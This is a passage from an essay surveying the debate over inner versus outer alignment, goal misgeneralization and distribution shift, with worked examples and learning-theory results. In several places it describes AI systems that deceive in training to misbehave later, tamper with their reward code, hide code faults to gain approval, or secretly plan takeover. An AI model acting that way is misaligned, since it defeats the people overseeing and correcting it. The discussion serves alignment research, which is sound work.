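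π covers both distributions as well as the rule, so unlabelled inputs can also help without any matches. If B tends to be true when deployment inputs come from a certain place, a learner that receives inputs from there can change its answer.

So averaging can shrink the problem but not eliminate it. The error now depends on how often a bad rule is true, rather than on whether one fits the data. The best learner uses the correct frequencies, which are given by π. A learner with mistaken expectations can do much worse. If it treats B as the likely rule when A is true nine times out of ten, its average error is 90%. Nobody can write down π for photographs or medical scans, so we cannot use this analysis to determine whether the error there is closer to 10% or 0.1%.

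### Which assumption each view gives up

The theorems on the two sides are compatible because they make different assumptions. With a deterministic, representable target and full coverage, zero error on P means zero error on Q. Without coverage, the error on Q can be anything up to 100%, and is guaranteed to be zero only if H contains no rule that matches f throughout training but differs from it in deployment. The linear model with a little variation in its second feature met that condition, but the learner in the XOR example did not.

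Wentworth assumed coverage for the sake of argument and gave up determinism and representability, which he thought real tasks violate. The learning theorists give up coverage but keep the fixed rule and, once we add A and B to the hypothesis space, representability. Missing coverage is a separate source of error for a learner that has not seen every input, and Wentworth's first objection to Hubinger suggests he would agree.

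In practice it is hard to satisfy all three assumptions at once, because the usual ways of securing determinism and representability make coverage harder to achieve. For example, the set of all C++ programs of up to a billion bits is so large that it very likely contains the true rule, but it also contains many rules that match the true one on the training inputs and differ from it elsewhere.

The same happens when more information is added to the inputs. Adding a newspaper's home city to each article made "local news" a fixed rule, but an article from a new city's paper is then an input that training never covered. A hospital could add each patient's age, symptoms and medical history to the scan so that identical inputs would more often have the same diagnosis, but each addition makes it less likely that the training set contains anyone like the next patient.

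## The view that a failure under shift is not a wrong objective

When a system fails in deployment on inputs that its training left out, it is natural to blame the data. Hubinger and others in the 2020 exchange wanted to define their terms so that such a failure would not count as a fault in the objective.

### Judging an objective apart from its data

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, aims at what people want. With infinite data, there are no new inputs to generalize to, so only the objective matters.

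In the two-bit example, only a model that always answers x1 has zero loss on all four inputs, so the loss is outer aligned. A loss based on the sour taster's labels is not outer aligned, because a model that matched every label would recommend unripe fruit. Hubinger's example of a wrong objective is a reward for making as many paperclips as possible, and no amount of data would make that reward match what people want.

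In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Wentworth used the term "outer alignment failure" more broadly. He applied it whenever any system could do well in training and badly in deployment. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that training never matches deployment exactly and that nobody can simulate every danger in advance. Practically every problem that appeared in deployment would then count as outer misalignment, and the term would no longer distinguish one problem from another. Hubinger left generalization out of his definition so that people could ask about the objective separately.

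Under the same definition, Hubinger never counts deception as an outer alignment failure. A deceptive model behaves well in training in order to misbehave later, so there must be some input on which it misbehaves and scores worse than optimal.

An outer aligned objective guarantees very little about the model that training produces, as the XOR learner showed. Good behaviour also requires a condition on what the model does on new inputs.

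### Breaking down and succeeding at the wrong thing

Vladimir Mikulik described that condition in *2-D Robustness* (2019). In a new situation, a system may break, or it may remain competent but achieve something other than its training objective. Both outcomes score badly on the objective, but Mikulik thinks the competent failure is generally more dangerous, because a capable system might resist being shut down. He therefore treats robustness as having two dimensions, capabilities and alignment.

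More robustness is always better if we measure it on a single scale, but it may not be if we measure capability and alignment separately, since we might prefer a system with the wrong aim to get confused in new situations. A commenter on the note adds that capability failures will probably become rarer as models grow, while alignment failures may get worse.

Mikulik concedes that the two dimensions are hard to measure. A single scale only requires comparing scores in training and deployment. Splitting the result in two requires judging what the system was trying to do, which behaviour alone may not reveal. The same commenter mentions robots that search for a plan and fail to find a good one on difficult tasks. An observer who assumed that the search was perfect would conclude that the robot had been given a different reward. Experiments can help, such as retraining the system slightly to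 see whether the problem goes away.

In the 2020 exchange, the commenter who had discussed the definition with Hubinger combined the two ideas into a formula:

outer alignment + 2-D robustness = alignment

Hubinger's version adds a step, the model's *behavioral objective*, which is the goal that best accounts for its behaviour. A model has *objective robustness* if perfect pursuit of that goal would also be acceptable by the standard of the training objective. A model with both objective robustness and outer alignment aims at the right thing. If it also has *capability robustness*, meaning that it pursues its behavioral objective well even on unfamiliar inputs, then it also acts well. Inner alignment, in Hubinger's narrow sense, is the part of objective robustness that concerns models which are themselves optimizers. The XOR learner doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, and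 its failure isn't an inner alignment failure in this sense.

These conditions are sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary. A model can turn out well even if its objective was flawed.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the competent kind of failure without assuming that the model contains a goal. They start from the situation in the XOR example, where two functions both score well on the training data and differ on the test data. Which one the learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers that a neural network starts from. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the training feedback was correct and, in the new setting,

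- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
- its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

Under the provisional definition, a model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour fits a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. A system that gets stuck or acts at random has misgeneralized, but this is not goal misgeneralization. The XOR learner might technically count as goal misgeneralization, since it computes XOR perfectly and two more examples would correct it, although "goal" is a strong word for a rule on two bits.

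### The maze with red exits

The same commenter in the 2020 exchange gave an example in which an outside observer could not distinguish a wrong objective from a failure under shift. A system has to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is red. One designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching a red object, and another gives the same reward for reaching the exit.

Suppose training could produce either of two models, one that goes to red objects and one that goes to exits. If the exit is the only red thing in each training maze, both models take the same routes and get full marks from both designers. In a new maze with a blue exit and a red box in a corner, the red-seeking model goes to the box and the exit-seeking model leaves the maze.

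The red-seeking model had the wrong objective if its designer rewarded red objects, because that objective rewards going to the box. If the designer rewarded exits instead, the objective was right, and the model learned something else that happened to fit the training data. The commenter points out that the model need not represent a goal internally for this to happen. Heading for anything red may just be a simple way to get a perfect training score.

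The difference becomes visible when the training set changes. Suppose that 10% of the training mazes now have a blue exit and a red box. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Training mazes | Red-seeking model | Exit-seeking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For red objects | All exits red | 1 | 1 |
| For red objects | 10% of exits blue | 1 | 0.9 |
| For the exit | All exits red | 1 | 1 |
| For the exit | 10% of exits blue | 0.9 | 1 |

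In the new mazes, the exit-seeking model scores higher under the exit reward, and the red-seeking model scores higher under the red reward. More varied data therefore fixes one designer's problem but worsens the other's.

The commenter also suggested that a wrong objective generally prevents training from producing an aligned model. The table shows that this depends on the data. When all the exits are red, a designer with the wrong reward could still get the exit-seeking model by luck, but would no longer get it after adding blue exits.

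The failure an observer sees also depends on the maze. Without the red box, the red-seeking model has nothing to head for and might wander about. That would look like the loss of competence in Mikulik's scheme, although the same model walked straight to the box when it was there.

### Would the objective have rewarded the behaviour?

The maze suggests a practical test, which is to score the system's behaviour in deployment with the stated objective and see whether the score is good. Ngo proposed a version of this in the exchange, in which bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if it would have scored highly under the training reward or a natural generalization of it. If not, Ngo called it an inner alignment problem when the model is an optimizer that chose the behaviour to further its own goals, and a plain robustness problem otherwise.

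For supervised learning, the test follows from Hubinger's definition. Suppose a model takes a bad action on a deployment input x. If the objective gives that action the best possible score on x, then some optimal model would take it even with infinite data, so the objective is not outer aligned. If another action scores better, no optimal model would take the bad one, because infinite data include x. The objective may still be wrong about other inputs, but it did not cause this failure.

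The sour taster's labels fail this test, but the losses in the XOR and straight-line examples pass because they penalize the mistakes made in deployment. The test can rule out the objective as the cause of a failure, but it does not show whether the cause is the data, as in the XOR example, or the hypothesis space, as in the straight-line example.

The wording "rated highly" is a problem when every behaviour scores equally low. In a maze with a blue exit and nothing red, the reward for red objects is 0 whatever the model does. Wandering about is not rated highly, so under Ngo's version the objective does not seem to be at fault. But walking to the exit also scores 0, so an optimal model could do either, and the objective fails Hubinger's definition. A safer test is whether the intended behaviour would have scored higher than what the system did.

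For real systems, whether the training feedback was at fault can depend on details that outsiders don't know. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When it was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that training had contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. However, the people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the feedback itself was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they had disagreed about such questions, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

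The test also assumes that an objective has a definite score for inputs outside the training data, which critics of the distinction dispute.

### Why the remedies differ

The commenter who proposed the maze says one reason for the split is that it helps people decide whether to change the objective or the data.

More data does not fix a wrong objective. Suppose the papaya taster disagrees with customers about 30% of papayas, and the learner has about a million rules to choose from, including the taster's. With 1,686 examples, the learner will very probably match the taster on at least 99% of fruit, so it will be wrong for customers between 29% and 31% of the time. With 16,860 examples, the range narrows to between 29.9% and 30.1%. The learner gets better at reproducing the taster's opinion, and a wider selection of fruit would only teach it that opinion about more kinds of papaya, so someone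 has to replace the labels to fix the error.

Shah and colleagues suggest several other remedies for cases where the labels are right and the inputs shift. One is more varied training data, which can remove the ambiguity, as the blue exits did. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and kept booking restaurants during it. Its training data would have had to include a pandemic, or something like one, to distinguish "where Alice likes to meet" from "in restaurants".

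Designers can also change the learner's inductive bias. A greyscale camera might prevent the maze model from learning to follow red, but only a designer who already suspects that colour is irrelevant would choose one. Shah and colleagues hope that understanding inductive bias better would make it possible to predict which goal a model will learn.

Another option is for the learner to keep every function that fits the training data and abstain, asking a person instead, whenever those functions disagree. In the two-bit example, four rules fit, and they disagree on both of the new inputs. A learner that kept all four would make no mistakes in deployment, but it would answer nothing. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring all the functions to agree may make a system too cautious to be useful.

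This kind of abstention does not protect against wrong labels. If the training set contains plenty of unripe papayas that the taster liked, all the rules that fit the data will classify them as tasty, so no disagreement will prompt a question. This is a good reason to check the objective first, as Shah and colleagues recommend.

The remedy doesn't always match the kind of failure. The commenter who gave the maze example admitted that changing the objective may sometimes be the easier way to fix a failure under shift, if another acceptable objective has a best policy that is easier to learn. For example, a designer who can't build mazes with blue exits might add a reward for approaching doors of any shape, even though nothing was wrong with the original objective.

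### From *Concrete Problems* to Google DeepMind's approach

Lists of AI safety problems separated the two failures before the 2020 exchange. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that can lead to accidents and grouped them by origin. Harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, come from a wrong objective function. Distributional shift and unsafe exploration are grouped under undesirable behaviour during learning. The remaining problem is an objective that is correct but impractical to evaluate often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the list's principle of classifying problems "according to where in the [technical AI design] process things went wrong".

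The list is still in use. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls it the classic statement of the modern safety problem and gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to clean faster. A reward that counts only cleaning speed would give this behavior a high score, so by the practical test the objective is wrong.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) implements something close to the practical test in software. Its small simulated worlds give the agent a reward function and also contain a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification when the two functions differ, and as one of robustness when they are the same but the agent still does badly, as it may after a distribution shift. Cases like InstructGPT are harder to settle because, outside a simulation,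 nobody has the hidden function written down.

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, where most of the gridworlds team worked, divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Their essay was the first post on the blog that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories.

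The company, now Google DeepMind, kept the separation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out its plans. The paper traces misalignment to specification gaming, where the specification is incorrect, and goal misgeneralization, where it is underspecified, so that several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. It treats many failures of competence separately, as "mistakes", such as when an AI overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

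The proposed remedies follow the same division. To improve the training signal, they want AI systems to help people judge outputs that are too hard to evaluate unaided, for instance by having two copies of a model criticize each other's answers. Even with a good signal, they write, a model may behave poorly outside its training distribution. They therefore propose training on a wider range of inputs, including ones that other systems find by searching for cases the model handles badly. They also want models to estimate their own uncertainty, so that doubtful cases can go to a more reliable judge.

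Proponents of this view don't claim that every failure has a single source. In one experiment they describe, AI systems trained where flattery earned a reward occasionally went on to alter the code that computed their reward. The faulty reward signal caused the flattery, which then generalized to tampering in a new situation. They also describe a hypothetical coding assistant that has both problems. It earns reward for every change that programmers accept, even if the code has subtle faults, and it learns to pursue acceptance rather than good code. Better rewards would remove the incentive to hide faults, but the assistant would still need training in situations where good code and accepted code differ.

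## The view that the line between the two failures cannot be drawn there

Sorting failures by whether the training objective would have rewarded them assumes that the objective can be separated from the data and that it gives a definite score to inputs that were not seen in training. Critics have disputed both assumptions, and the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that dividing failures this way makes alignment look harder than it is. Several of these objections arise because human goals are hard to write down. That difficulty is absent in the strict case, where one fixed rule labels every input and the learner can represent that rule, so some of the objections don't apply there.

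### Is the training environment part of the objective?

Wentworth started the 2020 exchange by arguing that every failure to generalize is a fault in the objective, provided that training finds the best available policy. His argument, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, goes like this:

1. Training maximizes the average reward over the training environment.
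2. This average is a good proxy for what we want only if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment.
3. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If that policy was optimal in training, then the proxy was a poor one, which is an outer alignment failure.
4. If the policy was not optimal in training, the optimizer failed to find the best one.

With full optimization, only the outer failure is possible.

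Wentworth's main example treats evolution as the training process and reproductive fitness as the objective. A virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread poorly on the mainland. The virus doesn't optimize anything, so he attributes the failure to the objective, because fitness on the island was a poor guide to fitness elsewhere. He says the same about birth control. Wanting it didn't reduce the number of offspring our ancestors had, because there were no pills to take, but it does reduce fitness now. But he counts masturbation as a true inner failure, because it was always available, and if it wasted some reproductive effort, better optimization would have removed it.

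Hubinger classes deception as an inner alignment failure, but Wentworth attributes it to the objective when the deceptive model is optimal in training, as it may be. For Wentworth, inner alignment failures include only models that exploit a flaw in the search. His biological example is a gene variant that biases which of a parent's genes are passed on and can therefore spread even if it makes the organism less fit.

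None of this depends on noisy labels or on a learner that is too simple. By Wentworth's definition, the objective in the XOR example is a poor proxy even though every label is correct. One commenter on the post imagined nearly the same situation, in which somebody tags every training input with a 0 and every deployment input with a 1, as x2 does in the XOR example. The commenter thought this amounts to replacing "Be aligned" with "Be aligned during training".

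*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly treats a proxy as a loss function together with a data distribution, so the right loss on the wrong distribution can still be a bad proxy. It proposes using several proxies, each with its own loss, distribution and limit on acceptable loss, instead of fitting everything people want into one.

Ngo's complaint that this makes almost every deployment failure an outer one applies even to dangers that came up in training. If the optimizer left the bad behaviour in place, the relevant cases must have been too small a share of the data, which would also be a flaw in the training distribution. Ngo added that in most plausible disasters an AI gains access to capabilities it lacked in training, and asked whether any such disaster could count as inner misalignment.

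Wentworth replied that training and deployment need not be identical, because a suitable architecture can be robust to the shifts that matter, and he mentioned methods that learn causal structure. But this makes outer alignment depend on the learner. In the XOR example, the loss is a poor proxy if the learner can represent all sixteen rules on two bits, but the same loss on the same data is a good proxy if the learner can represent only "x1" and "not x1". A designer who is told that outer alignment has failed would not know whether to change the labels, the data or the hypothesis space.

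Wentworth later added an update to the post. He accepted that the others used "outer alignment" for the objective alone, though he found the names misleading, and restated his conclusion as

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment

This is easy to prove in the strict case. Outer alignment means only the answer f(x) gets zero loss on any input x. Full optimization then gives err_P(h) = 0. If there is no generalization error, err_Q(h) = err_P(h) = 0. The XOR learner has the right loss and optimizes it fully, but it doesn't generalize.

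Wentworth's argument is therefore just as strong in the strict case. It shows that a correct loss is not enough, which Hubinger had never denied. Whether to call the missing part a fault in the "objective" is mostly a choice of words. Wentworth also argued that generalization error is a problem whether or not the model is itself an optimizer. Hubinger agreed with this point, which does not depend on how "objective" is used.

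### Does "infinite data" assume too much?

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thought Hubinger's definition was close to his own but objected to the phrase "infinite data". If the data covers every input that could ever occur, showing that an objective is outer aligned requires considering every possible situation. If it covers only the training distribution, obviously bad objectives can satisfy the definition.

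Shah's example of a bad objective comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, and she doesn't think to penalize lava. On a test map with lava in the way, the robot drives through it.

In Shah's version, the reward for touching lava is +100. Training contains no lava, so this reward doesn't affect the robot's behaviour in training, and the reward function looks outer aligned. Hubinger had suggested defining inner alignment as good behaviour according to the reward function. A robot that seeks out lava would also meet that definition, so the system would count as both outer and inner aligned even though the robot burns.

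Shah preferred to define outer alignment by behaviour on the training distribution and inner alignment, or robustness, by behaviour in deployment. In one version, the reward must encourage good behaviour in training and the learned policy must behave well in deployment. In another, behaviour must be good in training but only non-catastrophic in deployment, and the first condition makes the system useful while the second makes it safe. The lava-seeking robot fails the deployment condition in both versions, because people judge its behaviour directly rather than by the faulty reward. Shah also liked that the training condition is easier to check.

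The two definitions differ on errors that training never reveals. Suppose the papaya taster agrees with customers about every fruit except very soft ones, which only the taster likes, and the training set contains no very soft papayas. Under Hubinger's definition, the taster's opinion is a wrong objective, whereas under Shah's it is fine as a training objective and the failure is in how the learner generalizes. Using customers' opinions instead would not change any training labels, so it would not change the learned rule. Shah's definition is therefore more useful for deciding what to fix first, although the taster's opinion would matter once someone added very soft papayas to the training set.

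Turner criticized a similar division in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Daniel Ziegler, another alignment researcher, wanted guarantees that people can grade every training situation the AI can understand and that the AI will make at least an adequate decision in every possible deployment situation. Turner doubted that either guarantee is necessary, since probably no human would behave adequately in every possible situation.

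He also worried that demanding so much robustness could do harm. Suppose trainers search for situations in which a well-meaning AI would leave its laboratory without permission, and find one where it wrongly believes that someone outside will die before permission arrives. Penalizing the AI for leaving could make it less willing to help people in danger. Shah's condition is weaker than Ziegler's if it covers only situations that actually arise in deployment, but designers still have to guess what those are.

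Shah's objection loses most of its force in the strict case. We assume there that the loss agrees with f on every input, so we need not check each situation separately. Under both definitions, the XOR learner's failure is then one of generalization. Shah's weaker condition, however, would need a way to tell which wrong answers would be catastrophic, and the strict case doesn't provide one because f determines only which answers are wrong.

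### Rewards on inputs that nobody considered

The practical test is to check how the objective would have scored what the system did, but in the lava example it is unclear what counts as the objective's score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version in which Alice's reward depends on a classifier that she trained to recognize terrain. When the classifier is first applied to lava, its output is meaningless, and so is the reward. The program does give lava a score, but Alice never chose it. They call this a misspecified reward, but we could equally say that the classifier was right about all the terrain in its training data and failed to generalize.

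They suggest treating the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants instead of as a definition of it. In their model, a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her true standards:

Pr(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting training behaviour)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The true reward is a weighted sum, with one weight for each kind of terrain the robot crosses. The robot crosses no lava in training, so the lava term is zero whatever its weight is. What Alice wrote therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, just as training data in which x2 is always 0 say nothing about β2. A robot that recognizes this uncertainty and plans cautiously will avoid the lava.

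People may not be clear about the answer either. In 2023 Shah described an informal quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the quiz, an AI writes changes to a computer program and earns a reward when human programmers accept them. The programmers always judge the changes correctly in training, but in deployment the AI builds farms where captive humans spend all day accepting useless changes.

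A majority said this was outer misalignment. Shah added that the AI had noticed it was in training and had written useful code to hide a plan to take over the world. Almost everyone called this inner misalignment. But the second story is the first with more detail, so if the detailed version is clearly inner misalignment, the short one should be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

The quiz was small, and people quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. One reader defended giving different answers, saying that the first story was ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer problem. Still, Shah's explanation of the difficulty does not depend on the quiz results. The objective might be "how well the code works, as a programmer judges it" or "the probability that a programmer accepts it", and both fit every reward in training. The first gives the farms a low score and the second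 a high one, so we cannot classify the failure until we decide what reward the AI "would have" received on the farms.

Another reader replied that we often do know the answer, because we can run the reward program or ask the people who give the feedback. But they thought it made no sense to classify failures that way, since a reward the system never received in training cannot have affected what it learned. Shah agreed that this was a further reason for doubt.

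Looking only at the feedback the system actually received avoids the problem of the farms but leaves others. If good feedback means rewarding good code, both stories are inner failures. If it means rewarding good code written for good reasons, the second story is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded a deception. A system may also both receive some bad feedback and generalize badly, and there is no obvious number of bad labels at which the failure becomes an outer one. Shah therefore advised against sorting arbitrary failures into inner and outer. He would rather use the distinction to plan, by deciding what good feedback is, finding a way to provide it, and then looking for new situations where the AI would behave badly.

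He made an exception for simple cases, and people still use the categories for those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates a wrong objective with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators, but no better at finding correct answers. Its example of goal misgeneralization is a game-playing agent that learned to go where a coin usually was instead of to the coin itself. The feedback in training is enough to distinguish these cases, because it was misleading in the first and correct in the second.

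Ngo had also become more cautious about extending the training reward to new inputs by the time he wrote *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). He accepts that after a large shift there may be many reasonable ways to extend it, even for human evaluators. The practical test still works if the shift is small, such as playing Go against a person after training against a computer.

For larger changes, Ngo suggests asking what caused the bad behaviour. The failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible, and inner if the learner's inductive bias was. One way to measure this is by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Ngo also applies this question to goals represented inside a network and to systems that keep learning after deployment. A system whose goals change quickly under new feedback has an outer problem, because better rewards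 could have corrected it in time.

In the XOR example, the cause is clearly inductive bias, because there were no wrong labels to correct. But the measure works only if it is restricted to labels that were wrong. If someone reversed both training labels, a learner that flips its answer whenever x2 is 1 would learn "not XOR", which is wrong throughout training and right throughout deployment. Changing two correct labels would have prevented the deployment failure, but that doesn't mean the correct labels caused it.

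The objection about unsettled rewards fails in the strict case, because f gives every input a label and the loss has a definite value everywhere. But only the designer has this information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on all the training distributions. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective outside those distributions. The training inputs in the XOR example are likewise ambiguous between a loss based on x1 and one based on XOR.

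### One hard problem or two?

Turner mainly criticized a strategy for building aligned AI that he saw behind much of the discussion of inner and outer alignment. In this strategy, designers first write an objective that captures what they want so well that even a very intelligent system could safely maximize it. Then they train the system to care only about that objective. Turner thought both steps were extremely hard and unnecessary.

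Turner objected to the first step because he thought people would be building an opponent. An AI that cares only about how many diamonds a smart person expects from its plans does not care about diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the person, and Turner was 95% confident that such plans exist for any real-world objective. He noted that researchers had failed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a single strawberry.

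Turner also denied that a loss function has to describe the goal. He compared it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A loss changes a network step by step on the data the network receives, much as a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding it for lifting its front paws.

He argued against the second step by saying that people care about more than what activates their brain's reward system. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing his own reward. He thought that if human values came from what this terminology would call inner alignment failures, it would be a mistake to rule out the same route for AI. He counted this as about one bit of evidence against the two-step strategy, enough to double the odds against it.

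Hubinger had already conceded part of this, writing that the biggest mistake in the original terms was presuming that the right method is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes for it. He also gave Turner a looser version in private. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot solves a maze and touches a gold coin. The robot could earn the same rewards by caring about any metal disc, or by fooling the person with a fake video. Under the looser version, these alternatives don't matter as long as the robot learns to care about gold coins. Turner objected much less to this version, though he reports that Hubinger still expected to need extra data to rule out the alternatives.

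One reader accepted that perfect objectives are hard to write and that losses shape networks only indirectly, but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment should be harder than it looked, because designers who cannot determine a system's goals through the loss have even less control over the result. Turner's comparison with people shows that good values can arise without a perfect objective, but it does not answer this objection because it does not show that designers know how to produce those values.

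Much of Turner's case doesn't apply to a fixed rule that labels every input. A learner cannot game a loss based on f, because no wrong answer gets a good score. Turner conceded a similar point about chess, where a program can check who has won and he thought it fine to reward winning and leave the rest to training. He also objected that "infinite data" has no clear meaning for a system whose actions affect what it sees. For example, a person who swears off dentists will never learn what a visit to one is like. This objection doesn't apply to a supervised learner either, because its inputs come from P whatever it does.

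The comparison with a chisel still applies, because a loss affects the learner only through the inputs on which training computes it. If the loss in the XOR example favored the wrong answer whenever x2 is 1, training would go exactly as before, because no training input has x2 = 1. A learner biased toward rules with fewer inputs would still learn x1 and be right throughout deployment.

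## Which of the rules that fit does a learner choose?

An inductive bias toward rules with fewer inputs picks the right rule in the two-bit example. But it is hard to say why a rule with fewer inputs should be more likely to be correct, and networks trained by gradient descent have different biases.

### Green and grue

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about induction. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, an object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different colors for emeralds in 2031.

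Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the vocabulary. In ours, green seems simpler because the definition of grue needs a date. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People whose basic colour words were grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them green would be the rule with the arbitrary date.

Similarly, suppose that in the two-bit example a sensor reports x2 and z = x1 XOR x2 instead of x1 and x2. The input carries the same information, but the XOR rule is now "z" and the true rule is "z XOR x2". A learner that prefers rules with fewer inputs will choose z and be wrong throughout deployment.

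So a preference for simple rules needs a starting vocabulary. Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience supplies this vocabulary as distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound, and that a learner should prefer rules that use as few of these features as possible. If the features are the date and the kind of stone, "green" uses only the kind of stone and "grue" uses both.

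### A guarantee for rules with few features

Call a rule *k-sparse* if it uses at most k of the n features. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. For any such rule h, let A be the set of features that h or f uses. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if

m ≥ C · (d + k ln n) / ε · ln(1/(δε))

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all m training examples has err_Q(h) ≤ ε, for every deployment distribution Q that gives the features in A the same joint distribution as P does. The other features can change in any way, and may take values that never occurred in training. Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules on any fixed choice of k features. The term k ln n is the price of not knowing which features matter.

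The proof starts from the classical guarantee that err_P(h) ≤ ε for every k-sparse rule h that fits. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, so h and f disagree with the same probability under both, and err_Q(h) = err_P(h).

The XOR learner shows why it is not enough for P and Q to match on the features of the true rule. XOR also uses x2, so A contains x2, which changes from 0 to 1. If the learner chooses the rule "x1" instead, A contains only x1 and the guarantee holds. A designer can see which features the learned rule uses and ask whether they will shift, but cannot do this for the true rule.

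Suppose, for example, that a learner has 1,000 binary features and k = 2. There are 499,500 pairs of features with 16 rules on each, so at most 7,992,000 rules. The formula for finite hypothesis spaces then requires about 1,890 examples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Any two-feature rule that fits all of these examples is very likely to be wrong on at most 1% of deployment inputs, as long as the four or fewer features in A keep their joint distribution. Using 2,000 features instead of 1,000 requires only about 139 more examples. If the learner considered every possible rule on 1,000 bits, the same formula would require more than 10^302 examples.

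An exact match on A is a strong assumption. A second version of the theorem replaces it with a lower limit on the weight ratio, computed on the features in A alone.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate a two-dimensional input by 45 degrees, the rule "x1 is positive" becomes "x1 + x2 is positive", which uses both coordinates. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in this way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on the input only through k linear combinations of the features. In this version, P and Q must agree on the projection of the input onto the subspace that h and f together use.

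This requires more data, in proportion to n instead of ln n, and some rules must be excluded, such as those that compute a single linear combination and answer 1 if its whole-number part is odd. By choosing the direction of the combination, a learner can make such a rule fit any labels on arbitrarily many well-chosen points, so no amount of data is enough. The theorem covers rules built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, which include neural networks with the usual piecewise linear units. A rotation no longer changes which rules count as simple, but a nonlinear recoding, such as the sensor that reports z, still does.

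The theorem does not establish where the features come from or whether any practical algorithm finds the low-dimensional subspace. It also does not help when the true rule depends on a feature that never varied in training. If the label were x1 XOR x2, a sparse learner trained only on examples with x2 = 0 would choose x1 and always be wrong when x2 = 1.

Aaronson and colleagues used US census data to train a linear model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it on 80% of a sample of 81,451 Californians and tested it on the other 20% and on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used.

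| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The Californian results give no reason to avoid the 702-column model. However, the features do not fully determine income, so this is not the strict case, and Aaronson and colleagues claim only that sparsity is associated with transfer.

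### Why use a shortcut when a reliable feature is there?

A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in training but not in deployment. If the reliable feature is noisy, learners use the shortcut because it improves the training score. But networks also use shortcuts when another feature determines the label completely, which needs a different explanation.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) made the task as easy as they could. A linear rule on the reliable feature always gives the right label, and that feature's distribution never changes. The shortcut takes only two values in training, such as a grass or sand background in pictures of cows and camels, and agrees with the label more often than not. They found two reasons why linear classifiers still use the shortcut.

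One influence on the choice is geometric. When a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual losses gradually approaches the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Suppose the shape feature is 4 for a clear camel and 1 for an ambiguous one, and the background feature is 2 for sand and −2 for grass. Ambiguous camels and camels on grass are both rare, and the training set happens to contain no ambiguous camel on grass. The cow examples mirror the camel examples, with the signs of both features reversed.

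| Animal | In training? | Score using shape alone (weights 1 and 0) | Score using both (weights 0.4 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous camel on sand | Yes | 1 | 1 |
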